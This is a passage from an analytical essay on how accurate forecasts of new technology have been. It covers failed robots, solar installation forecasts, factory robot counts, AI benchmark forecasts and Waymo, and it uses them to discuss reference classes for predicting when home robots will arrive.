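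But the springs that made Baxter's joints safe also made its movements imprecise, so it could not do much of the work that small factories wanted done. The Danish company Universal Robots sold single arms that cost more than Baxter but were far more precise, and factories bought many more of them. Rethink released a more precise arm in 2015, but too few sold to save the company.

The two laundry machines failed for different reasons. Laundroid used cameras and robotic arms to recognise and fold clothes, and took five to ten minutes per garment. A family that washes 30 items a day and folds each one in 20 seconds would spend about 61 hours a year folding. Even if the $16,000 machine had worked perfectly for five years, it would have cost that family more than $50 for each hour it saved, which is too much for most families.

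FoldiMate would have cost about $6 for each hour saved, assuming that clipping on a garment took half as long as folding it. That could have made it a good purchase, but the machine could not handle socks, underwear or sheets, and the company never managed to put it into production. The working prototype and the attractive price on a website were poor evidence that anyone would be able to buy it.

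Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had about 10,000 robots when its chairman, Terry Gou, announced a plan to have a million. Five years later it had reached 4% of the target. Its robots could do simple, repetitive jobs, but many had trouble with the small parts inside a phone. Phone designs also changed every year, and engineers needed far longer to adapt an automated line than workers needed to learn to assemble a new model.

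Adidas wanted to make shoes close to its customers and deliver new designs faster. The two factories it built for this could make about a million pairs a year, a tiny share of the hundreds of millions it sells, and they suited only certain running shoes. Adidas closed them and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia, where most of its shoes were already made and labour was cheaper.

### Which of these problems remain

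Of the problems that made earlier robots fail, today's robots are most likely to overcome limited capability. Baxter could not place parts precisely, but cameras now let robots do some delicate work even with imprecise joints. Laundroid needed several minutes to fold a T-shirt. DYNA's robots have now folded 200,000 towels for paying customers, though robots are still very slow with items such as jeans and inside-out T-shirts.

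Costs other than the robot itself remain a serious problem. AgiBot's setup at a tablet factory took four months, the sort of delay that robot users complained about in 1983. Until general-purpose robots routinely learn new jobs from a few demonstrations, a forecast based on the robot's price will leave out large costs, as forecasts from the 1980s did.

Demand could also stall as it did in the 1980s, when robot makers depended on carmakers and shipments stopped growing after carmakers cut back. Humanoid makers now depend on buyers who mostly don't use the robots to save wages. If those buyers cut back, sales could flatten for several years even while the robots improved. Anyone who extends the current growth in shipments is assuming either that these buyers won't cut back or that factories will replace their demand in time.

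South Korea's mistake is easier to avoid with home robots that have capable hands, because they could do things that a phone cannot. Forecasters could still repeat it with robots that mostly talk, point and play games with children.

Cheap labour competes less with robots than it did when Foxconn made its plan, because wages in China have risen a great deal. A robot that could learn a new phone model in a day would remove one of the main advantages that Foxconn's workers had. Simpler machines are a more lasting source of competition for general-purpose robots, because they can use the same advances in AI. Better vision and learned control also help a fixed arm beside a conveyor, which needs no legs or large battery and may need only one hand.

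## Forecasts that came too late, and what the whole record shows

Most forecasters underestimated solar power and recent AI. Someone who knew only the failures in the last section might add ten years to every forecast about new machines, which would have made the solar and AI forecasts worse.

### Solar power

In its yearly world energy outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, predicted that the world would install 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2015. The actual figure was 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's news outlet, Unearthed. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the error lasted so long because the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures, then assumed that yearly installations would stay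 at about that level.

Researchers at LUT University in Finland, who studied all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, report in pv magazine that it did get total energy demand largely right.

The IEA also had reasons for caution, which it explained in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published after its 2018 outlook. Yearly installations had grown by 27% a year for five years and reached 97 GW in 2017. At that pace they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, while the combined targets of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Cheaper panels might not raise installations that far, because solar plants all produce most of their electricity in the daytime, so each new plant makes daytime electricity less valuable.

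Growth continued anyway. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the world installed 634 GW in 2025, close to the 656 GW given by extending the 27% trend from 2017. For 2026 the trend gives 833 GW, but the IEA now expects only 547 GW, which would be the first fall in annual installations in more than a decade. China has made solar producers sell their electricity on the open market, where they earn far less than before. In several other large markets, solar plants increasingly have to switch off at times to avoid overloading the grid. The IEA had described much the same problem years earlier. Its reasoning was sound, but growth lasted far longer than it expected.

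Commercial analysts made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Its competitor BloombergNEF acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it. In August 2026 BloombergNEF's forecast for the year was too high, and by November it had cut that forecast by 93 GW.

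| Forecast of yearly solar installations | Forecast | Actual or latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2002–2010, for 2015 | 1–5 GW | 50 GW | −98% to −90% |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019, for 2024 | at most 125 GW | 593 GW | −79% |
| 27% growth from 2017, for 2025 | 656 GW | 634 GW | +3% |
| 27% growth from 2017, for 2026 | 833 GW | 547 GW | +52% |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026, for 2026 | 649 GW | 556 GW | +17% |

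Forecasters who correct for one mistake can easily make the opposite one. The LUT researchers who had documented the IEA's low solar forecasts expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. The IEA and BloombergNEF now expect about 630 to 660 GW in 2030. US government forecasts went from too high to too low. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, the US Energy Information Administration's 1990 outlook expected solar to reach nearly 0.7% of the country's electricity four years before it did. From 2000 onwards, the administration's forecasts were consistently too low.

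*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* compares 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. All of them underestimated the fall. They averaged 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23%, but costs fell by 80%. The modellers were exploring scenarios and did not call these numbers forecasts, although governments used such models to plan. A simple Wright's law forecast from 2010 came much closer.

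Some recent forecasts of solar costs still seem too cautious. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that most studies put the cost of a large solar plant in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt. The world average is already about $500, which is below the top of that range.

### Robot prices and factory robots

Robot makers have also moved faster than some analysts expected. Unitree's average price in 2025 was already below IDTechEx's forecast for 2030, and humanoid shipments passed Berg Insight's forecast total for 2026 within six months. But these forecasts covered only prices and shipments, and nobody has shown that robots also began doing useful work earlier than expected.

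One long-range forecast for ordinary factory robots did well. IFR's *Foreword WR Industrial Robots 2016* (2016) predicted that the number in operation would grow by 12% a year, from 1.63 million at the end of 2015 to 2.59 million at the end of 2019. The first two rows of the table extend that growth rate beyond 2019. The outcome for 2021 is from The Robot Report, and the figures for 2024 are from IFR. The last row applies the 12% to yearly installations, starting from the 517,385 robots installed in 2021, which is a forecast IFR itself did not make.

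| Quantity | At 12% growth a year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in operation, end of 2021 | 3.25 million | about 3.5 million | −7% |
| Robots in operation, 2024 | 4.56 million | 4.66 million | −2% |
| Robots installed during 2024 | 727,000 | 542,000 | +34% |

The number of robots in operation is easy to forecast because most of the robots working in one year were already there the year before. Yearly sales are much less stable, and they grew by only 5% between 2021 and 2024. A forecaster could therefore be almost exactly right about how many robots factories have and badly wrong about how many they will buy. The number of humanoids in operation is not yet easy to forecast, because most humanoids are less than two years old.

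### Recent AI

In October 2026, Todd scored the previous 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

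| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
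| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row contrasts oddly with the earlier survey in which AI researchers expected a laundry-folding robot by early 2022. That forecast was several years too early, while researchers in the same field were decades too late in their forecasts for some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Moravec's paradox was well known by then, so they had some warning that they might misjudge difficulty in this way.

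Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early test scores. He says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

That argument supports an optimistic reading of RoboDojo, where the best success rate in simulation doubled twice in five months. But a success rate can't double once it passes 50%, so the argument is of little use for predicting progress over the last few percentage points, which matter most to a factory.

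Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he judges that they were right. AI gained capabilities earlier than forecast, but its effect on jobs did not come equally early. The tests in the table also all involve computer work, which AI can practise without waiting for anyone to build or repair a machine.

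### Self-driving cars

Some forecasts about self-driving cars have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be very hard to automate. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars were driving on public roads, with people on board who could take over.

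Companies then promised too much. In 2016 Ford said it would have a driverless car in commercial service by 2021, and in 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Neither happened. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. By then many observers thought driverless taxis were still far off.

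Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding and served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California, Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

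Whether the promises for about 2020 were wrong depends on which event they are judged by. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but nobody yet has a million robotaxis. The break-even date is still unclear. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division contains other businesses, and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion, so the loss doesn't show whether a taxi in an established service area like San Francisco pays for itself.

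General-purpose robots are likely to share several of Waymo's difficulties, including the need for human help. Remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, each needs help about once every ten hours. If helping takes two minutes each time, one person could look after roughly 300 cars. In the earlier supervision example, robots needed 99.9% reliability for one person to look after that many.

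The cars also seem good at stopping before a problem becomes an accident. They had one collision, counting even minor ones, about every 166,000 miles. A robot that can detect that it is stuck and wait would be worth much more than one that succeeds equally often but keeps pushing when it is stuck.

Idle time is another problem that robots share with robotaxis. Nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard finds that the need for remote help rose with miles driven, not with rides. A robot that spends half its shift waiting for parts or moving between jobs would also cost money during that time while earning none.

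Waymo's expansion has been slow because each new area takes work. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes five additions within a week. That is faster than Waymo has expanded in the past, but the added area is still a tiny part of the country. Setbacks can also affect many cars at once. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its rides in California dipped over the summer. A fault in software used by many robots would likewise affect all of them.

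Other parts of the comparison are less useful. A car has to avoid hitting things, whereas a robot has to handle them correctly. Roads also have lanes, signs and traffic laws. Carmakers already knew how to build a vehicle that lasts for years, but no one has built a dexterous hand that does. These differences suggest that manipulation could take longer than driving.

But mistakes by robots in some jobs do less harm than mistakes by driverless taxis. A driverless taxi can kill someone on its first trip, so it needs to be extremely safe before it earns anything, and in California it needs a regulator's permission for each new area. A laundry can use a robot that spoils one fold in a hundred. Robot makers can therefore start with easy jobs and improve their machines while customers pay for them. Home robots are closer to the taxis, because they work around children and hot pans, often with nobody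 trained to help.

### Why failures are easier to find

A person's view of AI forecasting depends heavily on whose forecasts they read. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd found the opposite pattern because he relied mostly on panels and surveys, whose typical participant is much more cautious than a chief executive who is selling a product.

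*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, falls in between. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. They later revised the figure to 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by more than it overestimated it.

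News coverage also makes forecasts that were too early seem more common than they are. Suppose that 50 forecasts of new products are too early and 50 are too late. A missed launch date makes a good story, so reporters return to 20 of the early forecasts. When a product arrives earlier than forecast, few people look up who had doubted it, and reporters return to only five of the late ones. Readers would see four early errors for every late one.

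The problem is worse for household robots. General-purpose ones don't exist yet, so every forecast of them whose date has passed was too early, and a forecast of 2060 can't be judged yet. If such robots arrived in 2032, many sceptical forecasts would prove too late at the same time. The long list of failures in the last section is therefore weaker evidence of general overoptimism than it looks, although sixty years without success does show that making such robots is hard. Undated forecasts such as "robots will transform the home" don't help either, because they can never be proved wrong.

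Researchers can avoid some of this bias by scoring every forecast on a list, whether or not it came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, he found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though the forecasts about computers and communications were much more accurate than the rest. Because Kahn and Wiener listed developments they expected, it is easier to detect excessive optimism in their forecasts than excessive caution.

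Fye and colleagues (2013) examined a broader collection of technology forecasts and found that they were about as likely to be too late as too early. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Forecasts that used quantitative methods did better on timing, as did those that looked only a few years ahead. If these results apply to robots, they are a reason to widen the range around each predicted date, but not to move all the dates in the same direction.

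### How the reference class changes the date

Suppose a forecaster estimates from their own analysis that home robots will break even in 2036, ten years from now. They then adjust the ten years by how wrong earlier forecasts were. If past events took twice as long as people predicted, for example, ten years becomes twenty.

| Reference class | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
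| Household robots, from RAND's 1964 survey | 24 years | More than 62 years | After 2052 |
| Halving the cost of solar power, from the average projection | 26 years | 4 years | 2028 |
| Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath, from Todd's forecast | About 5 years | About 1 year | About 2029 |
| AI progress in general, from *AI 2027* at 75% pace | 1 year | 1.3 years | 2040 |

If the forecaster combines the classes, the result still depends heavily on how they are weighted. When household robots get 40% of the weight and solar power and FrontierMath split the rest, the median date falls before 2030, but raising household robots to 60% moves it past 2052. The jump is this large only because the example treats each class as a single date. With a realistic spread around each date, the median would move more smoothly, but a modest change in the weights could still shift it by many years.

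None of these classes fits a home robot as a whole. Solar panels already worked when their costs fell sharply, so they are a better guide to the price of a useful robot than to when someone will build one. They are also unusually successful. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts* points out that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and it is too early to know whether robot hands will be an exception. FrontierMath is more relevant to a robot's software than to its hands. RAND's forecast covered the whole machine and its buyers, but the experts made it before the microprocessor existed.

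Driverless taxis may be the most useful comparison for the period after a robot first works without help. Waymo took about six years to expand from its first public driverless service to 14 cities, even though other companies already knew how to build the car.
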